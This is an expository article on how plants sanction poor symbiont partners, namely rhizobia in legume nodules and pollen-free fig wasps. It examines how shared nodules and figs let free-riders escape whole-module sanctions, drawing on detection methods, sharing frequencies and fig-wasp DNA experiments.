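# How shared infections weaken host sanctions against uncooperative symbionts

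## How hosts punish poor partners, and what changes when partners share

A symbiont is an organism that lives in or on a larger one, its host. Many plants depend on symbionts. Bacteria in the roots of peas and beans supply nitrogen, and tiny wasps pollinate figs. Biologists call the exchange a mutualism because both species gain from it. Individual symbionts differ in how much they deliver, and hosts often send less food to the tissue around a poor one, or shed that tissue altogether. This response is a sanction if it lowers the reproduction of partners that deliver less. But when a good partner and a bad one share a small piece of tissue, a host that can only feed or starve the whole piece will treat the two alike, and the bad partner may escape the sanction.

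Jandér (2016) notes that sanctions often re-use existing mechanisms that shift resources away from certain tissues. Plants in general drop unpollinated flowers, for instance, and Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, suggest that fig trees' sanctions are a modified form of this trait. A sanction therefore need not have evolved as a punishment, and the word does not imply that the plant intends one.

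### Nitrogen for carbon in the root nodule

Legumes, the plant family that includes peas, beans, soybeans and clover, can grow in nitrogen-poor soil because they house bacteria called rhizobia. Through nitrogen fixation, rhizobia turn nitrogen gas from the air, which plants cannot use, into usable ammonia.

Infection starts with an exchange of chemical signals. The root releases flavonoids, rhizobia in the soil detect them and release their own signal molecules, and receptors in the root recognise those. *The effects of ERN1 on gene expression during early rhizobial infection* (2023) describes what follows in two well-studied legumes. The bacteria attach to a root hair, whose tip curls around them, and they multiply inside the curl. A tube called the infection thread then grows inward through the hair, carrying the bacteria. Meanwhile, cells deeper in the root divide and form a small swelling,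 the young nodule. When the thread reaches the nodule, it releases the bacteria into the plant's cells.

There a plant membrane surrounds them and they change into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen. Bacteroids secrete ammonia to the plant and receive carbon compounds (malate, succinate and fumarate) for energy. In *Developmental fates and N2-fixing efficiency of terminally-differentiated versus undifferentiated bacteroids*, Sánchez-Cañizares, Ledermann and colleagues (2025) found an average of 89 nodules on a pea plant at flowering, with about 160 million bacteroids in each. Common bean had 125 nodules per plant and over 500 million smaller bacteroids per nodule.

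A rhizobium's evolutionary success depends on how many of its descendants return to the soil. Surviving bacteria do so when a nodule breaks down, and new seedlings pick up their rhizobia from the soil, not from the parent plant. Bacteroids can resume growth outside the nodule in soybean and common bean but not in pea, where only the nodule's undifferentiated bacteria, which never became bacteroids, leave descendants.

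### Pollen for a nursery in the fig

A fig is a hollow structure with hundreds of tiny flowers on its inner wall. One or more female wasps, called foundresses, enter the fig, pollinate the flowers, lay eggs in some of them and die inside. In about half of all fig species, including those described here, each flower produces either one seed or one wasp. The young wasps mate inside the fig, and the females fly off with its pollen to find another tree.

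In some fig species, the wasp pollinates without effort because the tree produces a lot of pollen, which dusts her as she leaves. In actively pollinated species, the tree makes far less, and the female has to gather it with her front legs, store it in pockets on her body and place it on the flowers. Placing it takes 2–5% of her time inside the receiving fig. A female that skips any of these steps can still lay eggs.

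Jandér and Herre measured how much a wasp loses by failing to pollinate in six fig species near the Panama Canal. They put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig. They then recorded whether the tree dropped the fig, which kills every larva in it, and how many offspring emerged from the figs that ripened. In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs ripened only 2.8% as often as pollinated ones, and those that ripened held 4.9% as many offspring. Multiplying these figures gives a wasp without pollen about 0.14% of the success of one with pollen. In *Ficus popenoei*, relative success was 67%. The two passively pollinated species showed no sanctions.

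Jandér and Herre also caught wild wasps and checked them for pollen. About 5% of those arriving at *F. popenoei*, the host with the weakest sanctions, carried none. Pollen-free wasps were about a tenth as common in the other actively pollinated species. This is consistent with sanctions keeping such wasps rare, but the pattern is based on four species. Wasps also share figs most often in *F. popenoei*, so the effects of weak sanctions and frequent sharing are hard to separate.

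### Why service should decay

Fixing nitrogen uses energy that a bacterium could otherwise use for its own growth. If several strains live on one plant, nitrogen from any of them helps the plant and so, indirectly, all of them, but only the strain that fixes it uses the energy. A strain that saves this energy should therefore leave more descendants and, over many generations, displace the others. The same reasoning applies to a wasp that saves time and effort by not pollinating. The argument would be much weaker if each plant carried a single strain and passed it on through its seeds, because that strain could then prosper only if the plant did. Legumes and figs, however, take in new, unrelated partners each time.

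A host could avoid the problem by refusing entry to bad partners, which biologists call partner choice. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (Westhoek, Field and colleagues, 2017) tested for this in peas. The researchers mixed a nitrogen-fixing strain with its non-fixing mutant at ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1 and counted the nodules each formed. If peas did not discriminate, the fixing strain's share of nodules should rise one for one with its share of the mixture, giving a slope of 1. The measured slope was 0.99. This makes sense because rhizobia switch on their fixation genes only once the partnership is under way, so a root has no nitrogen supply to assess before then. Legumes do reject many bacteria that give the wrong signals, but an otherwise good strain that has lost the ability to fix nitrogen still gives the right ones. After entry, however, nodules with the non-fixing strain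 grew to less than half the area of those with the fixing strain.

Denison (2000), in *Legume Sanctions and the Evolution of Symbiotic Cooperation by Rhizobia*, had proposed that this later response keeps rhizobia cooperative. A plant might act against individual bacteroids, for example with digestive enzymes, or against a whole nodule, by letting in less oxygen. Denison also recognized that nodules containing more than one strain could weaken a whole-nodule sanction, but nobody knew how common such nodules were in the field.

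Three years later Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested the hypothesis on soybean. They took a strain that normally fixes nitrogen and cut its fixation to an estimated 1% of normal by replacing the air around the nodules with argon and oxygen. They treated whole plants, half of a root system and single nodules, and the treatment roughly halved the bacteria's reproduction. Oxygen levels inside the non-fixing nodules fell within two days, so a reduced oxygen supply is the likely mechanism. A shortage of nitrogen in the bacteria probably doesn't explain the result, because the team estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteroids quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules.

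However, smaller nodules do not always contain fewer bacteria. Westhoek and colleagues cite a soybean experiment in which a non-fixing mutant had lost no fitness in nodules up to five weeks old. Timing may partly explain this. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, cite earlier work on peas in which the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules had not dropped significantly after 28 days but had fallen sharply by day 56. Counting bacteria in young nodules can therefore miss a sanction that is already under way.

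### One occupant or two

Nodules, figs and single flowers are modules, structures that house partners and that the host can feed or abandon separately from the rest of its body. A founder is a strain or individual that enters a module and starts to occupy it, and a module with two or more founders has a mixed infection. A whole-module sanction affects every occupant according to their joint output, while a within-module sanction affects one occupant and spares the others. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, point out that this distinction disappears when a module has one occupant, because starving the module and starving the occupant are then the same act. The soybean and single-wasp experiments are therefore strong evidence that sanctions exist, but they could not show how precisely hosts apply them.

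Suppose a partner that provides no service leaves *s* offspring, where *s* depends on how well the host feeds the module, and a partner that provides the service leaves *s*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of offspring it gives up. When each partner lives alone, the host feeds the provider's module well and the non-provider's poorly, so *s* is higher for the provider. If providing the service reduces a partner's offspring by 10% and the host halves the supply to bad modules, the provider leaves 0.9 offspring for every 0.5 the non-provider leaves.

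When both occupy one module and share equally whatever arrives, the provider leaves *s*(1 − *c*) and the non-provider leaves *s*. The non-provider's advantage is 1 to (1 − *c*), and the host can change this ratio only through a sanction within the module, not by feeding the whole module more or less.

Harsh treatment of shared modules may still hold the non-provider back, because the non-provider also competes with strains living elsewhere. The outcome depends largely on how the host responds to a half-productive module. If half the normal output is enough for full support, the non-provider escapes punishment. If the host treats the module as a failure, both occupants suffer, including the provider.

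Host anatomy could allow a more precise response. Each plant cell in a mixed nodule contains only one strain, as Underwood and colleagues note, so a legume could in principle cut off the cells of the poor strain and keep feeding the rest. Each wasp larva likewise sits in its own flower. In the fig species that Jandér and colleagues tested, though, trees sanctioned the whole fig, and experiments on legumes have given different results.

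Partners that share a host can also punish each other. Jandér and colleagues describe cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite the larger fish instead. Cleaners often work in pairs. A bitten fish usually swims away, so both cleaners lose a meal. But the male of the pair often punishes the female for cheating, and pairs cheat less than cleaners that work alone.

### Strains that differ in one gene

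The argon method cannot show what happens in a shared nodule, because the gas reaches both occupants. Researchers instead need two strains, only one of which fixes nitrogen. Natural strains make a poor comparison because they also differ in how well they swim, which antibiotics they produce and how firmly they attach to roots. A poor fixer may leave fewer descendants simply because it is a weak competitor, rather than because the plant punished it.

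Underwood and colleagues started from one good strain and disabled *nifH*, a gene for a core part of the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, by inserting a piece of foreign DNA. The resulting strain fixes no nitrogen and is conventionally called Fix−, while its intact parent is called Fix+. They also used a strain that fixes nitrogen at about 30% of the normal rate because it has an insertion next to *nifA*, a gene that controls the other fixation genes. Each strain carries a gene for a red or a green fluorescent protein, so a nodule containing both strains glows in both colours under the microscope. In the pea experiment of *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024), 15% of nodules contained both strains. To count the bacteria in a nodule, a researcher crushes it and runs the cells through a flow cytometer, which sorts them by colour and size. Size distinguishes the swollen bacteroids of peas from undifferentiated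 bacteria.

All of this assumes the label makes no difference. Underwood and colleagues competed red, green and unlabelled versions of the Fix+ strain against each other and found no significant difference in how many nodules each occupied, but with only four plants per comparison they could have missed a modest effect. *Host-specific fluorescence dynamics in legume-rhizobium symbiosis during nodulation* (2026) reports the same for three colours in another legume, *Lotus*.

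The labels used to tell strains apart can be badly misleading. Westhoek and colleagues used stains, an older method than fluorescence, and tried to judge which strain did better in mixed nodules from the area each colour covered. The fixing strain seemed to fill 31% of the nodule when it carried one marker and 75% when it carried the other. They concluded that the stains could reveal mixed nodules but not which strain did better inside them.

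The equivalent procedure for figs is simpler. Researchers open a ripening fig before the female wasps emerge and remove the male flowers, so the wasps leave without pollen but with their normal load of eggs.

### Failing to fix and gaining by it

A Fix− strain provides its host with no nitrogen, but it does not necessarily benefit from this. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (2022) divides poor strains into losers and cheaters, defining cheaters as those that can benefit by diverting resources from the host's needs to their own reproduction. Jones, Afkhami and Akçay (2015), in *Cheaters must prosper*, similarly require that a cheater raise its own fitness above average while pushing its partner's below average. They reviewed several of the best-studied mutualisms and found many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data showing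 that any met this definition. According to *Scent of a Symbiont* (2022), many mutations in rhizobia that harm the plant also make the bacterium a worse competitor.

Hoarding is one plausible way for rhizobia to gain by cooperating less. They can store a fatty reserve, polyhydroxybutyrate, until it makes up half their mass or more, and by one estimate that much could keep dormant cells alive in the soil for years. Bean plants gathered more nitrogen when they carried a mutant unable to store the reserve, so hoarding reduces the nitrogen the plant gets. Nodules of the hoarding strain were also smaller, which suggests that sanctions reduce the gain from hoarding. Nobody has shown that the pollen-free wasps of Panama gain anything by not carrying pollen.

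"Free-rider" is a broader term than "cheater". It covers any partner that delivers little or nothing and lives off what its co-occupants deliver, whether or not it evolved to do so. A laboratory Fix− strain is a free-rider when it shares a nodule with a Fix+ strain and draws on the food that the other's nitrogen brings in. Tests with such strains can show whether a host can single out a non-provider. Whether non-providers would spread in nature also depends on *c*, the amount they save by not providing. If a broken gene saves nothing, its carrier does only as well as its neighbour in a shared module, and does worse wherever it lives alone under sanctions.

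## Measuring how often partners share a module

A free-rider can live off another symbiont only if they share a module, so its success depends on how often partners share. For nodules, Westhoek and colleagues cite estimates of sharing from 2% to 74%. Some of this variation is real, because sharing depends on the number and mix of bacteria around the root. The rest comes from differences in how researchers look for a second occupant.

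### Finding a second strain in a nodule

DNA fingerprinting needs no engineered bacteria, so researchers can use it on plants dug up from a field. They crush a nodule, spread its contents on a plate and let single cells grow into colonies, called isolates. They then copy selected stretches of each isolate's DNA to produce a pattern of bands that differs between strains, so two patterns from one nodule mean that it contained two strains. Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues (2007) used this method in *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* and found that mixed nodules were common in annual lupines in the field, though they gave no percentage.

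The result depends heavily on the number of isolates tested per nodule. If the second strain makes up a tenth of the bacteria that grow on the plate, a sample of five isolates will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a sample of twenty will still miss it 12% of the time. Fingerprinting only one isolate per nodule can never reveal a mixed nodule. This is probably why *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* (Mendoza-Suárez, Andersen and colleagues, 2021), a review of these methods, lists fingerprinting as unable to identify mixed nodules.

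Plating can also make sharing look more common than it is, because some bacteria in nodules are not partners. Westhoek and colleagues mention bacteria with no genes for nitrogen fixation that enter nodules alongside true rhizobia. *Legume-nodulating rhizobia are widespread in soils and plants* (2023), a survey of the Hawaiian island of O‘ahu, reports only two nodules that held two different rhizobia, and notes that nodules can also contain other bacteria. Researchers have to put an isolate back on a plant to find out whether it is a partner. *Fast track to environmentally adapted rhizobia for growing soybean at northern latitudes* (2025) did this with strains from a citizen-science project, and most of those in its first screening could form only small white nodules, which usually do not fix nitrogen. The project was looking for good strains to give to farmers and did not measure how often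 strains share nodules.

Antibiotic markers make the sorting easier. Each strain resists a different antibiotic, so researchers can plate a crushed nodule on several media and see which strains grow. But this detects only living cells that will grow on a plate, and Mendoza-Suárez and colleagues warn that it often misses mixed nodules. In alfalfa, *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* (2016) combined plating with a test for strain-specific DNA and found mixed nodules in every pairing of strains, with counts from about ten to a million cells per nodule. A strain with ten cells is easy to miss, and it is debatable whether it should count as sharing the nodule, since it has gained very little there.

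Stains that turn one strain blue and the other magenta let researchers see which strains occupy the nodules across a whole root system without plating any bacteria. *Competition in the Phaseolus vulgaris-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2023) tested 30 strains on common bean, each against the same reference strain, with about 10,000 cells of each. Both colours appeared in 9% of nodules. But with seven of the strains, some nodules stayed partly or wholly unstained, probably because the bacteria had lost the plasmid, a small loop of DNA, that carried the marker. A shared nodule can then be mistaken for one that holds a single strain. The researchers could not re-isolate the bacteria to check because the staining procedure includes a heat treatment.

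In *Managing Friends and Foes*, 15% of nodules had two colours whether both strains fixed nitrogen, neither did or only one did, as one would expect if peas cannot choose between these strains at entry. Because fluorescent bacteria stay alive, the researchers could check the colours by growing bacteria from 26 two-coloured and 33 single-coloured nodules. The bacteria matched the nodule's colouring every time. This is good evidence that the colours are reliable, but samples this small cannot rule out an error rate of about 10%. If 9% of the single-coloured nodules contained an undetected second strain, the true frequency of mixed nodules would be nearly 23%.

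There was also an error in the opposite direction. Software counted about 14,000 nodules from images of the roots, and it could mistake two touching nodules of different colours for one large mixed nodule. Two-coloured nodules were indeed larger on average, even on plants where the strains differed only in colour. The culture test probably doesn't show how common this error was, because touching nodules would tend to separate when picked off the root.

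Stains and fluorescent proteins usually limit an experiment to two strains. To track more, Mendoza-Suárez and other researchers gave each strain a plasmid with its own short DNA sequence, or barcode, in *Optimizing Rhizobium-legume symbioses by simultaneous measurement of rhizobial competitiveness and N2 fixation* (2020). They could then identify the strains in a nodule by sequencing its barcodes. They tracked 84 strains in an agricultural soil and found up to six in a single pea nodule. Underwood and colleagues cite the study as evidence that more than 20% of nodules were mixed. But native soil bacteria carry no barcode, so a nodule shared by a barcoded strain and a native one would look like a single infection. Sequencing the bacteria's own genomes avoids that problem, but researchers usually pool many nodules to do this, so they can't tell which strains shared a nodule.

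### Dense inocula and wet roots

Jandér and colleagues give a range of 7–74% for the frequency of mixed nodules in laboratory studies. The frequency can vary greatly with experimental conditions, as a study of *Mimosa pudica* shows. Daubech and Remigi, in *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation* (2017), first gave each plant a million bacteria in a glass tube, and about 3% of nodules were mixed. They wanted more mixed nodules to study, so they moved the plants to agar plates and raised the dose to about 10 billion, which increased the frequency to about 20%. Because they changed the dose and the culture system together, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Both figures exclude very small nodules, which the sterilising agent might have penetrated.

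Two strains probably reach the same spot more easily in laboratory experiments than in ordinary soil. Mendoza-Suárez and colleagues point out that most experiments on swimming rhizobia used liquid or flooded material, whereas bacteria in moist soil hardly move except briefly after rain or watering. However, farmers who coat seeds with rhizobia create dense patches of bacteria near the seed, with few around the outer roots, so the frequency of sharing may well differ between parts of one root system.

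Dose cannot fully explain how common mixed nodules are. Underwood and colleagues gave their peas about 2.5 million bacteria, against about 9 million in *Managing Friends and Foes*, and both teams used descendants of the same parent strain. Yet Underwood and colleagues describe mixed nodules as relatively scarce and had to collect every one they could identify on seven plants. The teams used different pea varieties, containers and methods of identifying mixed nodules, and any of these differences could be responsible.

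### A model of chance encounters

Westhoek and colleagues tried to predict the frequency of mixed nodules from the mixture of strains around the root. They assumed that the two strains are well mixed and that bacteria enter nodules at random. If *p* is the fixing strain's share of the bacteria, *q* the non-fixing strain's share and *ε* the unknown chance that two bacteria enter the same nodule together, the frequency of mixed nodules is

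*F* = *pqε*.

The product *pq* is highest, at 0.25, when the strains are equally common. At a ratio of 1:10 or 10:1 it falls to about 0.083, so the model predicts three times as many mixed nodules in an even mixture as in either uneven one. In the experiment, with 10,000 bacteria per pot, the odds that a nodule was mixed were 3.5 times as high in the even mixture as in the uneven ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.9). On average, 2.02% of nodules were mixed. Dividing this by the average *pq* of the three mixtures, 0.138, gives an *ε* of about 0.15. With this *ε*, the model predicts that about 3.6% of nodules are mixed at 1:1 and 1.2% at the uneven ratios.

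Westhoek and colleagues also varied the dose, from 100 to 100 million bacteria per pot. Mixed nodules were more common at higher densities, as they expected, but this is weaker support for the model. If the chance of a second entry were proportional to density, ten times as many bacteria should produce about ten times as many mixed nodules, at least while such nodules are rare. Instead, the fitted percentage of mixed nodules rose by just under two points for each tenfold increase. The model works well for the proportions of the strains, but *ε* has to be measured separately for each density, soil and host.

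The formula also shows why an experiment with two strains can understate sharing in a diverse soil. If two bacteria enter a nodule at random from an even mixture of two strains, they belong to different strains half the time. With ten equally common strains, they would differ 90% of the time. Natural soils may have fewer double entries than a laboratory pot, but a larger fraction of those entries would produce a mixed nodule.

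### Counting dead wasps

Researchers count a fig's foundresses by opening the fig and looking for the wasps' bodies. Jandér and colleagues did this to make sure that their experimental wasps came from a single mother. They report that 76% of the wasps that pollinate *Ficus nymphaeifolia* end up in figs with more than one foundress, as do 93% of those that pollinate *F. popenoei*.

A dead wasp in a fig shows that she entered but not that she reproduced, and a badly decayed body is easy to overlook. Genetic tests on the young wasps can show which mothers reproduced if the mothers differ at the gene tested. Jandér and colleagues put two foundresses into each of 28 figs, and in nine figs both carried the same version of a mitochondrial gene. Testing only that gene would have missed about a third of the shared figs, so the team needed markers that vary more to tell those families apart.

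### From shared modules to sharing partners

The fig percentages count wasps, whereas the nodule percentages count nodules, and the two are not comparable until one is converted. Suppose a fraction *f* of modules have two founders and the rest have one. In 100 nodules with *f* = 0.20, the 20 shared nodules contain 40 founders and the other 80 contain one each. So 40 founders out of 120, or one third, share. In general, the fraction of founders that share is

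2*f*/(1 + *f*).

Applied to the nodule figures, the formula gives:

| Host and conditions | Source | Nodules shared | Founders that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea, 10,000 bacteria per pot | Westhoek and colleagues | 2% | 4% |
| *Mimosa*, lower dose, tubes | Daubech and Remigi | 3% | 6% |
| Common bean, about 20,000 bacteria | *Competition in the Phaseolus vulgaris-Rhizobium symbiosis* | 9% | 17% |
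| Pea, about 9 million bacteria | *Managing Friends and Foes* | 15% | 26% |
| *Mimosa*, higher dose, plates | Daubech and Remigi | 20% | 33% |
| Top of the laboratory range | Jandér and colleagues | 74% | 85% |

The formula nearly matches the fig data. In *F. nymphaeifolia*, 41% of figs have a single foundress, so *f* is 0.59 and the formula predicts that 74% of wasps share, compared with the reported 76%. The small gap arises because some figs have three or more foundresses. If shared modules contain *m* founders on average, the fraction becomes *mf*/(1 − *f* + *mf*), and an *m* of about 2.2 gives 76%. The simple formula would also underestimate sharing in the pea nodules that held up to six strains.

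Selection compares how many descendants each type of partner leaves, so it depends on the fraction of founders that share a nodule. A free-rider's average success depends on how many free-riders live alone and how many live beside a provider. Reading "20% of nodules are mixed" as "20% of strains are sheltered" would underestimate the sheltered fraction by two fifths.

The converted figure is still an average over both types of partner, and the rarer type shares a larger fraction of its modules. In Westhoek and colleagues' model, 12 nodules in every thousand are mixed whether the non-fixing strain makes up one in eleven bacteria or ten in eleven. When it is rare, about 97 nodules in a thousand contain it, and 12% of those also contain a fixing strain. When it is common, about 915 nodules in a thousand contain it, and only 1.3% of those are mixed. Sharing therefore gives free-riders less protection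 from sanctions as they become more common.

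## Testing whether a host can single out one insect in a fig or flower

Researchers cannot tell whether a host treats two founders in one module alike without knowing how many offspring each founder left and how many it would have left in different company. Jandér and colleagues made this comparison in the fig *Ficus nymphaeifolia*. As far as they knew in 2012, nobody had clearly established how precise a host's sanctions were in any mutualism.

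### Two mothers in one fig

At least three mechanisms could explain why wasps without pollen left fewer offspring in the single-wasp experiments. A larva may grow better on endosperm, the food store that forms in a fertilised flower. An unfertilised flower may be less likely to swell into a gall, the chamber in which a larva develops. Or the tree may send less food to a fig that has few seeds. The first two mechanisms act on individual flowers, so a wasp without pollen would have fewer offspring even if she shared the fig with a pollinator. The third acts on the whole fig, so she can avoid the loss by sharing the fig with a pollinator.

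Jandér and colleagues therefore put two foundresses into each fig, either two pollen-free wasps, two pollen carriers, or one of each. Each vial of experimental wasps held only sisters, so the researchers could get the family's DNA profile from spare ones. Mesh bags kept other wasps out of the figs. The second wasp went in 5–10 minutes after the first, and in the mixed figs the researchers alternated which type entered first.

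Just before the offspring would have emerged, the team collected the figs and counted the young wasps. In each mixed fig, they aimed to test the DNA of 20 daughters and 20 sons. They then multiplied each mother's share of the tested offspring by the total count to get the size of her brood. In the unmixed figs, they credited each mother with half the offspring.

They compared four hypotheses, each of which predicts a different combination of results:

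| How the tree responds | Pollen-free wasp compared with the carrier in the same fig | Pollen-free wasp beside a carrier, compared with beside another pollen-free wasp | Carrier beside a pollen-free wasp, compared with beside another carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the whole fig; one pollinator is enough | Equal | More offspring | Equal |
| To the whole fig; food rises with pollination | Equal | More offspring | Fewer offspring |
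| To each flower, with some benefit to its neighbours | Fewer offspring | More offspring | Fewer offspring |
| To each flower only | Fewer offspring | Equal | Equal |

The comparison within a mixed fig shows whether the tree's response reaches individual flowers. Unmixed figs are needed to show whether a pollen-free wasp benefits from her companion and whether the companion does worse as a result.

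### Half the brood

The analysis included 28 mixed figs, each with one pollen-carrying wasp and one pollen-free wasp. Of these, 23 were on one tree and five on another. On average, the pollen-free wasp produced at least half of the daughters and half of the sons. On both trees, a pollen-free wasp also had significantly more offspring when she shared a fig with a pollen carrier than with another pollen-free wasp. The tree was therefore responding to the fig as a whole, and the pollen-free wasp benefited from her companion's pollen.

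Finding no difference is persuasive only if the experiment could have detected one. Suppose the tree sanctioned single flowers, and this halved a pollen-free wasp's brood without affecting her companion's. The pollen-free wasp would produce a third of the offspring in a mixed fig. Testing 20 daughters per fig gives a sampling error of about 11 percentage points for one fig, but only about 2 points for the average of 23 figs. Real variation between figs adds uncertainty, but the share of about one half on the tree with 23 figs is still hard to reconcile with a sanction that strong. The five figs on the other tree would be weak evidence on their own.

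It is also possible that the tree treats flowers separately but the pollen reached the pollen-free wasp's flowers too. Pollen tubes can grow sideways into neighbouring flowers, and the wasp might prefer to lay in flowers that her companion has already pollinated. Jandér and colleagues reply that either process would limit the number of flowers available to her, so she would be unlikely to produce half the brood.

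*Fitness reduction for uncooperative fig wasps through reduced offspring size* (Jandér, Dafoe and Herre, 2016) gives a further check by measuring the size of daughters from the same experiment. Figs with two pollen-free mothers produced smaller daughters than figs with two carriers, although the difference was significant only on the tree with more figs. In the mixed figs, daughters of pollen-free mothers were no smaller than the carriers' daughters. If the penalty worked flower by flower, any daughters that grew in unpollinated flowers should have lowered their family's average size. The carrier might have pollinated so many flowers that few such daughters existed, but the pollen-free mother's offspring escape the sanction either way.

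Sharing a fig with a pollen-free wasp significantly reduced a pollinator's brood on only one of the two trees. On the larger tree, a pollen-carrying wasp left about as many offspring beside a pollen-free wasp as beside another carrier, which suggests that one pollinator is enough for a fig. On the smaller tree, she left fewer beside the free-rider, as one would expect if food for the brood increases with pollination.

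Neither tree's results settle the question. On the larger tree, the second carrier did not significantly raise the number of seeds, so even a tree that fed its figs strictly by seed number might have treated the two kinds of fig almost alike. On the smaller tree, the pollen-free mother produced 95% of the tested daughters in one of the five mixed figs and all of them in another. Three of the five lacked a full count of males and females, so the researchers estimated the sex ratio. When they left out the figs that had ripened early, the effect on this tree was in the same direction but no longer significant.

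The pollen-free wasps were also artificial, because researchers had removed their pollen. Wasps of this species usually have eggs to spare and spend their whole time inside the fig laying and pollinating, so a wasp that skipped pollination could perhaps lay more eggs. A wasp whose pollen has been removed gets little of this benefit. The experiment therefore tested whether the tree treats pollinating and pollen-free wasps differently, not whether a wasp benefits from skipping pollination. A natural free-rider that saved time might produce more than half of a shared brood.

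Jandér and colleagues expect closely related figs to respond the same way, because the sanctions they know of in those species differ only in degree. This is plausible, but they assigned offspring to mothers in only one species.

### How much there is to escape

Sharing a fig with a pollinator helps a free-rider most where the sanction on a lone free-rider is severe. Jandér and Herre's estimates of the sanction include abortion (the tree dropping the fig) and the number of offspring, but not their size. In three of the four actively pollinated species in Panama, daughter wasps from unpollinated figs weighed 50–80% as much as those from pollinated figs.

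To find out what small size costs a wasp, Jandér, Dafoe and Herre measured the heads of more than 9,000 wild wasps, some of them newly emerging and others foundresses that had reached a fig. They then applied Bayes' theorem:

P(foundress | size) = P(size | foundress) × P(foundress) / P(size).

P(foundress) is the overall chance that an emerging female becomes a foundress, between 0.3% and 1.2% depending on the species. The other two terms on the right come from the range of head sizes among foundresses and among emerging wasps. Larger wasps were more likely to become foundresses in all four species. The table combines these estimates with those of Jandér and Herre.

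| Fig species | Success of a lone pollen-free wasp, from abortion and offspring number | Chance that her daughter becomes a foundress | Wasps that are alone in their fig |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | 0.14% | 75% | 52% |
| *F. nymphaeifolia* | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| *F. popenoei* | 67% | 94% | 7% |

The success and daughter columns give percentages of the value for a lone pollinator. Their product is a wasp's overall success, which for a lone pollen-free wasp in *F. nymphaeifolia* is about 3% of a lone pollinator's. She avoids most or all of that loss if she shares the fig with a pollinator, and about three quarters of wasps in this fig species share a fig. In *F. popenoei* nearly every wasp shares, but a lone pollen-free wasp has 63% of a lone pollinator's overall success, so she has much less to gain from sharing.

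The daughter column is less certain than the others. It depends on the assumption that a wasp stunted by an unpollinated fig has the same prospects as a wild wasp that is small for some other reason. The figure for *F. citrifolia* also comes from a single tree, where the daughters' estimated head size was far below the range the researchers plotted for wild wasps.

### When a tree drops the whole fig

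Aborting a fig cannot target one mother's offspring, so the DNA test in *F. nymphaeifolia* could only cover the parts of the sanction that act in figs that ripen. Jandér and colleagues calculate that reduced offspring numbers account for an average of 52% of the total loss in the Panamanian species and 93% in eight Old World species.

Abortion also depends on how many wasps have entered. Wang, Dunn and Sun (2014), in *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism*, put one, three, five, seven or nine wasps into figs of *Ficus racemosa*. In each fig, either all of the wasps carried pollen or none did. Trees dropped about 60% of the figs that held a single pollen-free wasp. The rate fell as the number of wasps rose, and trees dropped no figs that held seven or more, even unpollinated ones.

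A pollen-free wasp may also avoid having its fig aborted by sharing it with other pollen-free wasps, even when no pollinator is present. In *F. nymphaeifolia*, only one of 25 undamaged figs with two pollen-free wasps aborted, whereas up to 60% of figs with a single pollen-free wasp had aborted in earlier experiments on the same trees. In *Host sanctions in fig–fig wasp mutualism*, Guan, Peng and Yang (2007) tested figs with one or two foundresses, and all ripened except a few with a single pollen-free wasp.

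However, larvae may do poorly even in a fig that stays on the tree. In the unpollinated figs of *F. racemosa*, more female larvae died as the number of foundresses rose, and each mother left fewer offspring. Wang and colleagues estimate that the overall sanction became stronger as pollen-free wasps were added, despite the lower risk of abortion. Guan and colleagues also found that going without pollen reduced the brood most noticeably when two wasps shared the fig. Counting only abortions would therefore make pollen-free wasps appear to protect one another, even though their offspring do worse when they share a fig.

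Abortion in *F. racemosa* may not be a sanction. Sun and Wang (2019), in *Foundress numbers and the timing of selective events*, used some of the same data and report similar abortion rates with and without pollen. They conclude that selection against pollen-free wasps begins later, when larvae die in their galls. Wang and colleagues, however, attribute abortion to both the number of wasps and the presence of pollen. If Sun and Wang are right, the tree drops figs that too few wasps have entered, and a lone pollinator's fig is about as likely to be aborted as a lone free-rider's.

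Kulkarni, Naik and Borges (2024), in *Who holds the reins?*, studied what keeps a fig of this species on the tree. They cut off the egg-laying organs of some pollen-carrying wasps, which could then pollinate but not lay, and combined them with pollen-free wasps that could lay but not pollinate. Of the figs holding only one pollen-free wasp, 69% aborted. Adding five of the non-laying pollinators reduced this to 8%. Pollen-free wasps also protected figs. Of the figs holding only one non-laying pollinator, 82% aborted, and adding nine pollen-free wasps reduced this to 15%.

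Both seeds and galls therefore seem to help a fig survive. This makes sense because galls draw in food from the plant around them, and the female wasps that grow in them carry the tree's pollen to other trees. A tree that dropped every seedless fig would lose that pollen. The individual percentages are unreliable, though. Kulkarni and colleagues tested one non-laying pollinator together with one pollen-free wasp in two sets of figs, and 69% aborted in one set and 25% in the other. The fall in abortion across the whole range of wasp numbers is more convincing than any single step.

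### Testing without DNA, and why totals are not enough

Removing the egg-laying organs also lets researchers identify mothers without genetics, because if only one wasp in a fig can lay, all the offspring are hers. Wang and colleagues used this in a second experiment, in which one pollen-free wasp entered a fig and seven non-laying pollinators followed 24 hours later. Her offspring survived better than those of a lone pollen-free wasp but not as well as those of a lone pollinator, so the other wasps' pollen had saved some of the free-rider's offspring.

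The rescue was probably incomplete because the pollen came late. Wang and colleagues infer that the sanction starts soon after egg-laying, and by the next day it may have been too late to save some larvae. In the *F. nymphaeifolia* experiment, the two wasps entered within minutes of each other, and the free-rider did as well as the pollinator. The experiments also used different species, so comparing them cannot prove that timing is the reason, but it suggests that a free-rider needs a pollinator to arrive at about the same time.

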